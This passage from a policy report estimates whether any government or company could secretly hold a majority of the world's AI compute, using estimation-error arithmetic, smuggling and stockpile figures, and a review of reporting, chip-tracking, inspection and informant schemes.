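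Readers of *AI 2040* have objected to that conclusion. One argued that China might gain from the agreement even if its covert project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. Another noted that the American and Chinese governments could both run larger covert projects than any outsider could. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

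The estimate also depends on the assumption of a one-year head start. A government that expected an agreement might begin to stockpile earlier, when nobody was yet tracking chips closely. The estimate further assumes that both powers have agreed to look for hidden chips. No such agreement exists today, so a government faces fewer inspectors but also has less reason to hide its chips.

Estimates of how long secret compute takes to detect are much harder to find than estimates of its size, and the known cases are only a rough guide. About seven months passed between the reported Sunway test and the first press reports, and Huawei's purchases went on long enough for TSMC to deliver millions of dies. Both cases were discovered, so they probably understate how long a well-kept secret can last.

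### Chips in a warehouse

Chips in storage draw no power and give off no heat, so satellites and electricity records can't detect them. Only sales records, informants or a physical search could reveal a stockpile. Stockpiling is probably how a government could hide the most compute for a short time, especially if it prepared an ordinary-looking data centre in advance and moved the chips in later. CoreWeave's experience suggests that installation would then take a few weeks to three months.

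Chips in storage do no computing, however, and their share of the world's stock shrinks quickly because that stock grows so fast. A government that stored a million H100e at the end of 2024 would have held about 15% of the world total. A year later the same chips would have been 5%, and after the world's stock tripled again they would be less than 2%.

Stored dies are even less useful without memory to go with them. The Institute for Progress reports that Huawei had stockpiled about a year's supply of memory. An estimate that converts every stored die to H100e would therefore exaggerate what Huawei could have switched on at short notice. A share of compute owned should still include finished chips in storage, but a share of running compute should exclude them until somebody installs them.

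### What intelligence agencies may know

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit informants and buy satellite images far beyond a research group's budget. A government can also require companies under its jurisdiction to hand over customer records. *How to Catch a GPU* accepts that agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than its own analysis suggests.

A government that discovers a rival's secret site may not disclose it. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years. A rival government could likewise know about a secret data centre that every public estimate leaves out.

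Two sources hint that AI compute monitoring is less developed. ChinaTalk hopes that the US government secretly has a credible estimate of China's compute but does not claim to know of one. The Institute for Progress recommends that intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", which suggests that it considers their present methods inadequate. Neither is strong evidence, because people outside government might not hear about a successful programme.

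*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) finds that, with serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years. Because this finding is about what governments could build, it offers little reassurance about what anyone can detect now.

An open national effort could become far larger than any of the hidden holdings above. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a US project with enough public money could reach about 27 million H100e, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025, with power supply as a main constraint. But an effort on that scale would need visible funding from Congress and a large part of the chip industry's output, so outsiders would know it existed even if the government kept the exact number of chips secret.

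Neither the United States nor China publishes a count of the accelerators it already has in classified systems, and outsiders cannot tell whether the true numbers are closer to tens of thousands or to a million.

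## Could an actor hold a majority while estimates put it below half?

If the world total is 20 million H100e, one million hidden H100e could give an actor a majority only if estimates already put its share at 45% or more. Estimates can also be wrong about chips that nobody hid, or accurate only for an earlier date. The thresholds below are new calculations that use the published estimates as inputs.

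### How much would have to be hidden?

Let v be the share that estimates give an actor and, as before, T the estimated world total and x the actor's hidden compute. If estimators have misassigned the hidden chips to other owners, T stays the same and the actor reaches half when:

x = T × (0.5 − v)

If nobody has counted the hidden chips at all, the actor reaches half when vT + x equals half of T + x, which gives:

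x = T × (1 − 2v)

The second amount is always twice the first, because correcting a misassigned chip also reduces everyone else's total.

| Estimated share of 20 million H100e | Misassigned compute needed for half | Uncounted compute needed for half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 million | 18 million |
| 25% | 5 million | 10 million |
| 35% | 3 million | 6 million |
| 40% | 2 million | 4 million |
| 42% | 1.6 million | 3.2 million |
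| 45% | 1 million | 2 million |

An actor with an estimated 5% share of the world's AI compute could hold a majority only if it also owned nearly half of the compute credited to others, or a hidden stock almost as large as the entire known stock. Epoch AI's highest estimate for smuggled compute is 1.6 million H100e. Secretly holding that much would give an actor a majority only if its estimated share were already at least 42%, assuming the chips had been credited to other owners. If the chips were missing from the world total, its estimated share would have to be at least 46%.

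An actor might have both misassigned and uncounted compute. Each uncounted chip moves the actor half as far toward a majority as a misassigned one. An actor estimated at 42% would reach exactly half with 1 million misassigned H100e and 1.2 million uncounted, because it would then hold 10.6 million of 21.2 million.

The amount of misassigned compute needed to hide a majority grows with the world's stock. At 60 million H100e, misassigning 1.6 million would hide a majority only if the actor's estimated share were already above 47%. A secret stockpile of fixed size therefore matters less each year, but smuggling remains as important if it grows as fast as the market.

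### When nobody has hidden anything

An actor with an estimated 40% of compute holds exactly half if it has 1.5 times the estimated amount and the estimate for everyone else is right. But the estimate for everyone else may also be wrong, and the two errors can add up or offset each other.

Suppose the 90% interval for the actor's compute runs from the estimate divided by f to the estimate multiplied by f, and the same is true of everyone else's compute. Epoch AI's typical interval corresponds to an f of about 1.5. Suppose also that the two errors are independent and log-normal, with each estimate as the median.

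The actor has a majority if its compute divided by everyone else's is more than 1. For an estimated share s, the estimated ratio is s ÷ (1 − s), which is two-thirds at 40%. The chance of an unnoticed majority is the chance that the true ratio is above 1 when the estimated ratio is below 1.

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference between two bell curves. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way from the middle, so each curve has a standard deviation of ln f ÷ 1.645. If the two errors are independent, their squared standard deviations add, so the difference has a standard deviation √2 times as large as either curve's. The 90% interval for the ratio therefore extends a factor of f^√2 each way. For f = 1.5, that factor is 1.77.

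There is a 5% chance that the true ratio lies above its interval. The top of the interval sits exactly at 1 when the estimated ratio is 1 ÷ f^√2. Converted back to a share, this is:

s = 1 ÷ (1 + f^√2)

The chance that an actor holds a true majority is more than 5% when its estimated share is above 36% for f = 1.5, or above 27% for f = 2.

| Estimated share | Chance of a true majority, f = 1.5 | Chance, f = 2 |
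|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 35% | 4% | 15% |
| 40% | 12% | 25% |
| 45% | 28% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The interval for everyone else's compute may be narrower than the actor's, because that total combines many owners' holdings and some of the errors should cancel out. With a factor of 1.5 for the actor and 1.2 for everyone else, the 5% threshold rises from 36% to 39%.

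If the estimators were overconfident, and their 90% intervals contained the truth only 70% of the time, the threshold for f = 1.5 would fall to 29%, and an actor at an estimated 40% would have a 23% chance of a majority instead of 12%. The few disclosures so far can't rule out such overconfidence. The table also uses only the estimates as evidence. Someone who knows, for instance, that the actor could not have paid for enough chips for a majority should assign a lower chance.

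### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The calculation assumed that the two errors are independent. But many mistakes affect the estimates for several owners at once, and a wrong price for Nvidia's chips affects nearly all of them.

Suppose that Nvidia made 12 million of the world's 20 million H100e, that an actor owns 8 million, and that the price assumption is too high, so the true number of Nvidia chips is 20% above the estimate. The world total becomes 22.4 million. What happens to the actor's share of 40% depends on what it owns:

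- If 60% of its compute is Nvidia's, as for the world as a whole, its share stays at 40%.
- If all of its compute is Nvidia's, its share rises to 43%.
- If it owns no Nvidia chips, its share falls to 36%.

For the all-Nvidia actor to hold half of the total, 16 million out of 32 million, the true number of Nvidia chips would have to be double the estimate. If estimators had undercounted only that actor's chips, their true number would only have to be 1.5 times the estimate.

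Epoch AI warns that two companies' intervals in its ownership data may overlap even though the company with the lower median has little chance of being ahead, because both intervals include the same uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. In the error formula, if half of each error's variance is shared, f^√2 becomes f. The 5% threshold then rises to 40% for f = 1.5 and 33% for f = 2.

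Mistakes about who bought a chip have the opposite effect, because they credit one owner's chips to another. If an actor is estimated to own 8 million of 20 million H100e, and another 2 million that it owns were credited to others, it actually owns half. An undercount by a factor of 1.25 is therefore enough to hide a half share.

Nvidia's statements limit such mistakes among the hyperscalers. If the five together take slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, one of them can have more than estimated only if the others have less, or if the group's share is wrong. The group's share is therefore better known than any member's. The evidence for AMD is much less precise, and Epoch AI puts Meta's share of most AMD models sold in 2025 at anywhere from 30% to 60%. But AMD is so small that the gap between those two figures is only about 0.3 million H100e, or 1.5% of the world total.

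### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

The world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's data on chip production. At that rate, it grows by a factor of √3.3, or 1.82, in six months, so about 45% of the total (0.82 ÷ 1.82) is newer than a six-month-old estimate.

Suppose the old estimate correctly put an actor's share at 35%, and the actor has since taken 70% of the new chips. If the new chips provide 45% of current compute, the actor's share is now 0.35 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.45, or about 51%, a majority even though the old estimate was correct when it was made.

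Growth has been slower recently, with new capacity growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You). If the stock grows at that rate, only 37% of it is less than six months old. The same actor would then hold 48% and would need a little over seven months to pass half.

| Share of new chips taken over six months | Share now, 3.3-fold growth | Share now, 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | 35% |
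| 50% | 42% | 41% |
| 60% | 46% | 44% |
| 70% | 51% | 48% |

The slower rate may not last. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. If Rubin sets off another surge, estimates will go out of date faster.

Delay and error can also combine. With f = 1.5, an actor with an estimated 35% share has a 4% chance of actually holding a majority on the date of the estimate. Six months later, under the faster growth rate, that chance is 17% if the actor took half of the new chips and 53% if it took 70%.

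However, Nvidia and its investors would notice one buyer taking 70% of the new chips, even though someone who only reads a table of shares could miss it. From a starting point of 20 million H100e, the buyer would need to purchase about 11.4 million in six months, which would cost $169 billion at the B200's price of about $14,800 per H100e. Epoch AI expected the whole industry's capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, so the chips alone would account for about a third of six months' spending.

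A table can also mix dates. Epoch AI counts most chips when the vendor books the sale, but it mostly counts xAI's chips when a data centre starts running, which it says usually produces underestimates. This hardly matters for an owner as small as xAI. But if an actor held exactly half of the world's compute, and it and everyone else were growing 3.3-fold a year, counting its chips three months later than the rest would make its share appear to be 43%.

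The unit of measurement can also hide a majority when an actor's chips are unusually new. In the year covered by Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold and 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If no chips were retired, that year's chips supplied 78% of the inference capacity but only 62% of the compute. An actor with 30% of the older chips and 60% of the new ones would then have 53% of the world's capacity for agentic inference but 48% of its compute, so a count in H100e would put it just below half.

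### Google

Google owned about 5 million of the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. To have had a majority, it would have needed another 5 million that estimators had credited to others, or 10 million that they had missed. Epoch AI lists only about 3.4 million H100e under unnamed non-Chinese owners. If Google had secretly owned all of those chips, its share would have been 42%.

An ordinary counting error is also unlikely to have hidden a majority. If the other counts were right, Google would have needed three times its estimated compute to reach one. The largest known error in a chip count overestimated Amazon's Trainium2 chips by a factor of 1.79. If Google's compute had been underestimated by the same factor, its true share would have been 37%. For an actor with an estimated share of 25%, the error formula gives about a 0.1% chance of a majority for f = 1.5 and 3% for f = 2. The 3% figure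 is too high, because Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs extends only about 20% either side of its midpoint.

These figures are almost a year old, and Google has bought many chips since. A deliberately generous calculation can allow for those purchases. By You's estimate, Broadcom shipped TPUs worth about 2 million H100e in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. The calculation assumes that Broadcom also shipped 1 million in the first quarter, that shipments doubled again to 4 million in the fourth, and that Google kept all 8 million. It also assumes that the world's stock grew 2.6-fold to 52 million, that Nvidia made 60% of the new chips, and that Google bought 15% of those, a share that Epoch AI considered unlikely for 2025. Google would now have about 16 million H100e, or 31% of the total.

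More realistic assumptions give a lower figure. Broadcom forecast that its AI revenue would grow 30% in the fourth quarter, which suggests about 2.6 million H100e of TPUs. It also planned to deliver 1 gigawatt of TPUs to Anthropic in 2026, which is about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, by Epoch AI's conversion. If Google also bought 9% of Nvidia's new chips, its share would be about 23%, slightly lower than a year earlier.

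So Google is very unlikely to hold a majority today that the estimates have missed. It could still gain control of a majority by leasing other owners' chips, but that would change who uses known chips and wouldn't mean the chips had been miscounted.

### Chinese companies together

Estimates put Chinese companies at just over 5%, so an undercount would have to be enormous to hide a majority. Even adding up the high end of every source gives a share well short of half. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and domestic chips total 1.36 million H100e. The top of the smuggling range adds 1.6 million, and the top of ChinaTalk's range for chips rented abroad adds 1.8 million. The sum is 4.8 million, or 24% of the world total. A secret state cluster of another million, missing from every count, would raise the share to about 27%.

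Delay doesn't change the conclusion. If the world's stock has grown to 52 million, Chinese companies starting from 4.8 million would have needed two-thirds of all new chips in 2026 to reach half. Huawei's expected output for the year, less than 4% of Nvidia's, is far too small for that.

Even a Chinese majority of this kind would not necessarily belong to one actor. Epoch AI groups the companies together because it lacks more detailed data, and says the category does not mean ownership by the Chinese government. The rented chips would also stay in other countries, whose governments could cut off access to them.

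### OpenAI and Anthropic together

OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips, so their shares are better measured by the compute they use. Epoch AI's medians for the end of 2025 add up to 2.9 million H100e, about 18% of the 16 million that may have been running. The upper limits of the two companies' intervals add up to 3.9 million, which would be 33% if only 12 million were running. Even if both upper limits and the lower total were right, the two companies together would have been well short of half.

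Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected them to take about 30% of the compute added in 2026. At that share, if the running stock grew 2.6-fold from 16 million to 42 million H100e, they would now be using about 10.6 million, or roughly a quarter. They would have needed 70% of the new compute to reach half. Even from the high starting point of 3.9 million out of 12 million, they would have needed about 61%. A hidden majority is therefore very unlikely for this pair too.

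That could change within a few years. In Epoch AI's naive illustration, the pair starts with a 20% share at the end of 2025, and that share grows by a third each year. It would reach 27%, the 5% threshold for f = 2, around January 2027, and 36%, the threshold for f = 1.5, around January 2028. It would reach one half in early 2029. For between one and two years before the median estimate passed half, depending on f, the data could not exclude a majority with 95% confidence.

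Publication delays would make this harder. Epoch AI took nine months to publish its estimates of use for December 2025. At the same rate of growth, a pair with 40% on the date of the data would have about half nine months later.

New financing could also make ownership harder to trace. Millward reports that Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. That would be about a tenth of the world total Patel forecasts for then, which is just over 200 gigawatts. Depending on the contracts, the legal owner of those chips might be a developer, an investor or a company set up for a single project.

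Two rivals' combined majority would come under a single actor's control only if they merged or another party, such as a government, took over both.

### False alarms

The error formula works the same way above one half. For f = 1.5, an actor with an estimated 55% has a 28% chance of holding less than half, and at an estimated 60% the chance is 12%. An observer could be 95% sure of a majority only if the estimate were at least 64%, or 73% for f = 2. With f = 1.5, an estimate between 36% and 64% leaves the observer less than 95% sure whether the actor holds a majority.

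Raising the alarm early avoids missed crossings but makes false alarms very common. Of the actors with an estimated share of exactly 36%, 19 out of 20 would not have a majority. If a missed crossing and a false alarm would do equal harm, an observer should declare a majority at an estimated 50%. If a missed crossing would do four times as much harm, the observer should act once the chance of a majority passes 20%, which for f = 1.5 happens at an estimated 43%. Few people would agree on the right ratio of harms, since rivals who believe a false alarm may start a race that is hard to stop.

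Ordinary mistakes could produce a false alarm. Epoch AI's double counting of Oracle's chips added about 1 million H100e to the total. The same mistake would make an owner with 9.5 million H100e out of 20 million appear to have 10.5 million out of 21 million, which is exactly half. Leaving compute out of the world total can also inflate an actor's share. If the counts miss 10% of the world's compute and the actor owns none of the missing part, an apparent share of 55% is really 49.5%.

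TPUs are a likely source of false alarms in the next few years. According to TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026), that output would be in the same range as Nvidia's projected shipments. Google will not keep all the chips. Broadcom plans to deliver 5 gigawatts of TPUs to Anthropic in 2027 and expects Anthropic to become its largest customer for custom accelerators that year.

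Suppose TPUs and Nvidia's chips each make up 45% of one year's new compute, and Google buys a tenth of the Nvidia chips. An estimator who credits every TPU to Google, which was correct until the end of 2025, would put Google's share of that year's new compute at 49.5%. If Anthropic bought 40% of the TPUs, Google's true share would be 31.5%.

Grouping owners together can also produce a majority that no single actor holds. The five American hyperscalers have an estimated 71% share, and for f = 1.5 the chance that counting error explains their majority is below 1%. But they compete with one another, and any group will exceed half if it includes enough owners. A reported group majority is a false alarm unless there is evidence that one decision-maker could direct all the group's chips.

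## What would reveal a majority sooner?

Companies already know most of the facts that estimators have to guess. Google knows how many TPUs it has, Nvidia knows whom it billed, and cloud companies know which tenants use their chips. Governments could require these companies to report this information, and estimators could make better use of the figures they already have.

### Reporting large clusters

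The United States came close to such a requirement in 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that companies report their largest AI clusters every quarter, including any they planned to acquire in the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). The presidential order behind the proposal called for companies to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

Quarterly reports would mainly have reduced delay. Companies would have had to notify the department by 15 January for the quarter ending in December, then answer its detailed questions within 30 days. Officials could have had figures for the end of 2025 by about the end of February, before Epoch AI published its own in April and September.

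The proposed rule would have applied only to clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed or 100,000 at 16 bits, and the proposal didn't specify which format to use. Google's first two Omaha buildings, at 40,000 and 48,000 H100e by Epoch AI's count, would each fall below both figures, although they would count as one cluster if a fast enough network joined them. A company could own a large share of the world's compute in smaller, separate clusters and report none of it. A rule requiring each company to report its total holdings would close that gap.

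The proposal also covered only people and organisations under US jurisdiction, so it would have given officials good figures for American owners' compute but not for the rest of the world's.

The time needed for reporting is a weak objection. The department expected all the companies together to spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports, roughly the working time of two or three people. The need for secrecy is a more serious objection, and the department itself called the information extremely sensitive.

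The new president revoked the 2023 order behind the proposal. A new order in January 2025 directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions under the old one that conflicted with the new policy (Federal Register, 2025). In early 2026, a tracking site's entry for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* listed no matching final rule, so the proposal will probably not be finalized.

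### Registers of chips

A register would list every accelerator with its owner and location. It would reduce the errors in dividing Nvidia's sales among buyers, especially for the 3 million or so H100e that Epoch AI lists under "Other".

CNAS proposed a partial register of chips in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, would use its existing powers to require notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled AI chip. These notices would not cover chips that American companies buy and keep in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. Even a complete register can be wrong, as TSMC's records of Huawei's dies were.

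The US licensing rule of November 2026 for chips going to Southeast Asia and Brazil will produce some of these records as a by-product. Exporters don't need a licence if the buyer's parent company is headquartered in the United States, but they must report the sale (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The rule also covers use, so exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is only about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions.

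Data from the licence applications could therefore replace part of ChinaTalk's wide estimate of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But the Bureau of Industry and Security collects the applications for enforcement, and its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not commit it to publishing a total.

The US government has dropped two broader schemes. The November rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* (Tom's Hardware) describes a later draft that tied licences to a buyer's planned computing capacity and treated shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips more leniently. The draft disappeared from the government's list of pending rules within weeks.

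### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make it harder to move exported chips in secret. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods the draft would allow: inspections, statements by companies, and location signals ("pings") from the chips. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

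A ping works because signals take time to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Networks also add delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to identify the country a chip is in, but usually not the building.

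Estimates of smuggling depend heavily on a guessed detection rate. Location checks on a random sample of exported chips would measure the missing fraction directly, although some chips would fail to respond because they are broken, switched off or in storage. But smuggled chips are a small part of the world total, so these checks could settle only a close case involving China. They would not reveal a majority that an American company built legally at home.

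The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about Foster's account.

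Nvidia itself has since weakened the case for infeasibility. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. The software now monitors just over 100,000 GPUs, equal to about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by October 2025.

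The security objection is harder to settle. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could exploit the location feature to compromise the systems that rely on the chips. Supporters reply, in Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. But the clause they quote only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function. It doesn't forbid a company from adding one. It also doesn't address the narrower worry that any extra code may contain a flaw. A ping needs much less access to a chip than a kill switch does, so the added risk, though not zero, is probably small.

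The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues that officials can safely approve more exports if they can verify locations. Some sellers take a similar view. An American server company with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the new rules were a hurdle for honest buyers, but that it would gladly adopt Nvidia's software if that helped those buyers get approval.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. A House committee approved it in March, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July the plan was to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Sen. Jim Banks's office. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures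 for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), but Congress had yet to vote on the final defence bill. The version Faisal describes would accept "inventory monitoring" as an alternative to location tracking, so it might not lead to any pings.

### Surveys of energy use

A compulsory energy survey would find the medium-sized data centres that satellite analysts have no time to examine. Since 2024, the European Union has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their installed power and electricity use to a European database every year. A site with fewer than 400 H100s can reach that threshold.

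The EU's reporting scheme for data centres doesn't require operators to report how many accelerators they have or who uses them. The EU publishes only combined figures, to protect trade secrets, and exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. The scheme also covers little of the world's compute. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate the EU's share at less than 5%.

A similar survey in the United States would cover far more, but the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, has had trouble getting such data. In early 2024 it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, then withdrew the order within weeks after miners sued. In 2026 it began pilot surveys of data centres in Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia. The pilots can show which questions operators can answer, but data from three regions won't give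 a national total.

Any of these surveys would be much more useful for estimating compute shares if respondents also reported how much of the IT power serves accelerators and which accelerator models they use. An estimator could then convert power to H100e without guessing the type of chip.

### Inspections

Any system of reports depends on some way to catch false ones. An inspector doesn't have to count every chip. If a fraction p of the chips on a site's list are missing, and the inspector looks for m of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

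1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If 1% of a site's chips are missing, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the site is supposed to have 10,000 chips or 500,000. The inspector would need to read serial numbers, but not the data or models on the machines.

Nvidia already inspects customers' sites after delivery, and its count revealed that Megaspeed chips were missing. The US government may not need a new law to conduct inspections. The Defense Production Act, which the 2024 proposal relied on, lets the president order inspections of a company's premises, including for studies of American industry.

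Inspectors can check only the sites on a list. Inspections would reveal that chips are missing from a declared data centre, but not which undeclared one they went to. Inspectors can also establish where a chip is and who owns it more easily than who rents it, because the renter's identity is in a contract.

Governments would resist inspections of military sites most of all. Declaring their total compute would reveal less than an inspection, and the United States and Russia have made similar declarations in a more sensitive field. Under the New START treaty, they exchanged counts of their deployed nuclear warheads every six months until 2022. Those counts were credible partly because each side could inspect the other's bases, but no treaty gives anyone a similar right to inspect computers.

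### Rewards for informants

The US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026, and the bill's sponsors then asked the House to take it up (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Under the bill, people who give BIS credible information about illegal chip exports would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected (*US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports*, 2026).

CNAS estimates that several of the smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, which would mean a reward of at least $20 million to $60 million for an informant. The rewards are modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Informants receive 10% to 30% of each penalty, so these payments imply $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties.

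Informants can reveal what no instrument can, such as a shell company's real owner or a stock of chips in a warehouse. But rewards for informants come out of fines, so there is no reward unless somebody broke the law. An employee who knew that a company had quietly but legally bought or leased half of the world's compute could not claim one. A worker on a classified government project would risk prosecution for disclosing it.

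BIS would also need more investigators to follow up on more tips. Its budget was $191 million when CNAS wrote, and the White House had asked for $313 million. CNAS calculated that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double what BIS spent enforcing export controls.

### Who would see the figures?

Companies treat their chip counts as trade secrets because a rival could use them to judge how large a model a company can train or how many customers it can serve. Most reporting schemes address this concern by keeping what companies report confidential. Under the 2024 proposal, the department could have published this information only if the president decided that withholding it would harm national defence.

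That protects the companies, but it also means the president would decide whether anyone found out if the US government were itself gaining control of a majority through leases, nationalisation or emergency powers. The proposal's definition of who must report lists citizens, residents and organisations formed under US law, but doesn't mention federal agencies. Reports would also tell the government where the largest clusters are, which it would need to know to take them over, so a reporting rule could help it gain a majority without making that majority easier to notice.

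Publishing shares in broad bands would reduce both problems. A statistical agency could announce each quarter that no owner held more than 30%, or that one held between 30% and 40%, without revealing anyone's chip count. The agency would need the legal independence to publish figures that embarrass the government, and it would also have to count the compute that federal agencies own or rent. Even then, a determined government could withhold its classified holdings. Independent estimates are therefore worth continuing even where official reporting exists, because they at least limit how far official figures can depart from chip sales data without somebody noticing.

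### What estimators can do now

One improvement that needs nobody's permission is to publish an interval for each actor's share, instead of the single number readers usually see. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, for example, give Google roughly a quarter of global AI compute and the United States around 75%, with no range for either. Omitting the range does little harm at those levels, but for an actor estimated at 45%, it could hide the fact that the actor may already have a majority.

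Readers can't work out the interval for an actor's share from the interval for its chips. Suppose an actor has an estimated 8 million H100e and everyone else has 12 million, and that each figure could independently be off by a factor of 1.5. Dividing the actor's upper limit of 12 million by the estimated total of 20 million gives 60%, which is too high because the total would also be larger if the actor had more chips than estimated. The right method is to divide the actor's compute by the total within each round of the simulation and then take the middle 90% of the results, which gives an interval of 27% to 54% here.

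Estimators could also put ownership and use in the same table, for the same date. For each actor, the figure that comes closest to control is:

compute available = owned + rented from others − rented to others

A developer that leased half of the world's chips would then appear at the top of the table instead of at zero. The contracts needed to estimate the two rental terms are mostly private, so the intervals would be wide at first.

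Publishing estimates faster would also help. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year, 59% of it is newer than a nine-month-old estimate, but only 26% is newer than a three-month-old one. Nvidia and Broadcom report their revenue every quarter, so estimators could publish a provisional figure within weeks and correct it later. They would have to revise more often, and a public log of the changes would help readers tell a revision from a real shift in shares.

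Finally, estimators could agree in advance on an estimated share that triggers a warning, perhaps 36%, where typical errors leave a 5% chance that the actor actually holds a majority. Most warnings at that level would be false, so they should lead only to modest checks, such as buying new satellite images, looking for large leases and asking the actor for its own figure.

### What one answer would be worth

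Suppose the actor with an estimated 8 million H100e gets such a request. That estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5. The estimate of 12 million for everyone else could be off by a smaller factor, 1.2, because some errors cancel across many owners. The actor then publishes its chip count. As with Amazon's statement about its Trainium2 chips, there is still some doubt about the date and the conversion to H100e, so the new figure could be off by a factor of 1.1.

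| Actor's compute | Everyone else's | 90% interval for the share | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated at 8 million, before disclosure | 12 million | 30–51% | 7% |
| Discloses 8 million | 12 million | 35–45% | under 0.1% |
| Discloses 10 million, extra chips previously uncounted | 12 million | 40–51% | 7% |
| Discloses 10 million, extra chips previously credited to others | 10 million | 45–55% | 50% |

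If the actor confirms the estimate of 8 million, that number alone almost rules out a majority. If it discloses 10 million, the interval is just as narrow, but estimators also have to find out where the extra 2 million came from. They could learn that from Nvidia's sales records but not from the actor's own count.

An actor with 8 million H100e can end the suspicion by publishing its count, but publishing would only increase suspicion of an actor with 10 million. Refusing to publish is therefore evidence of a larger holding, but only slight evidence, because either actor would also have trade secrets to protect.
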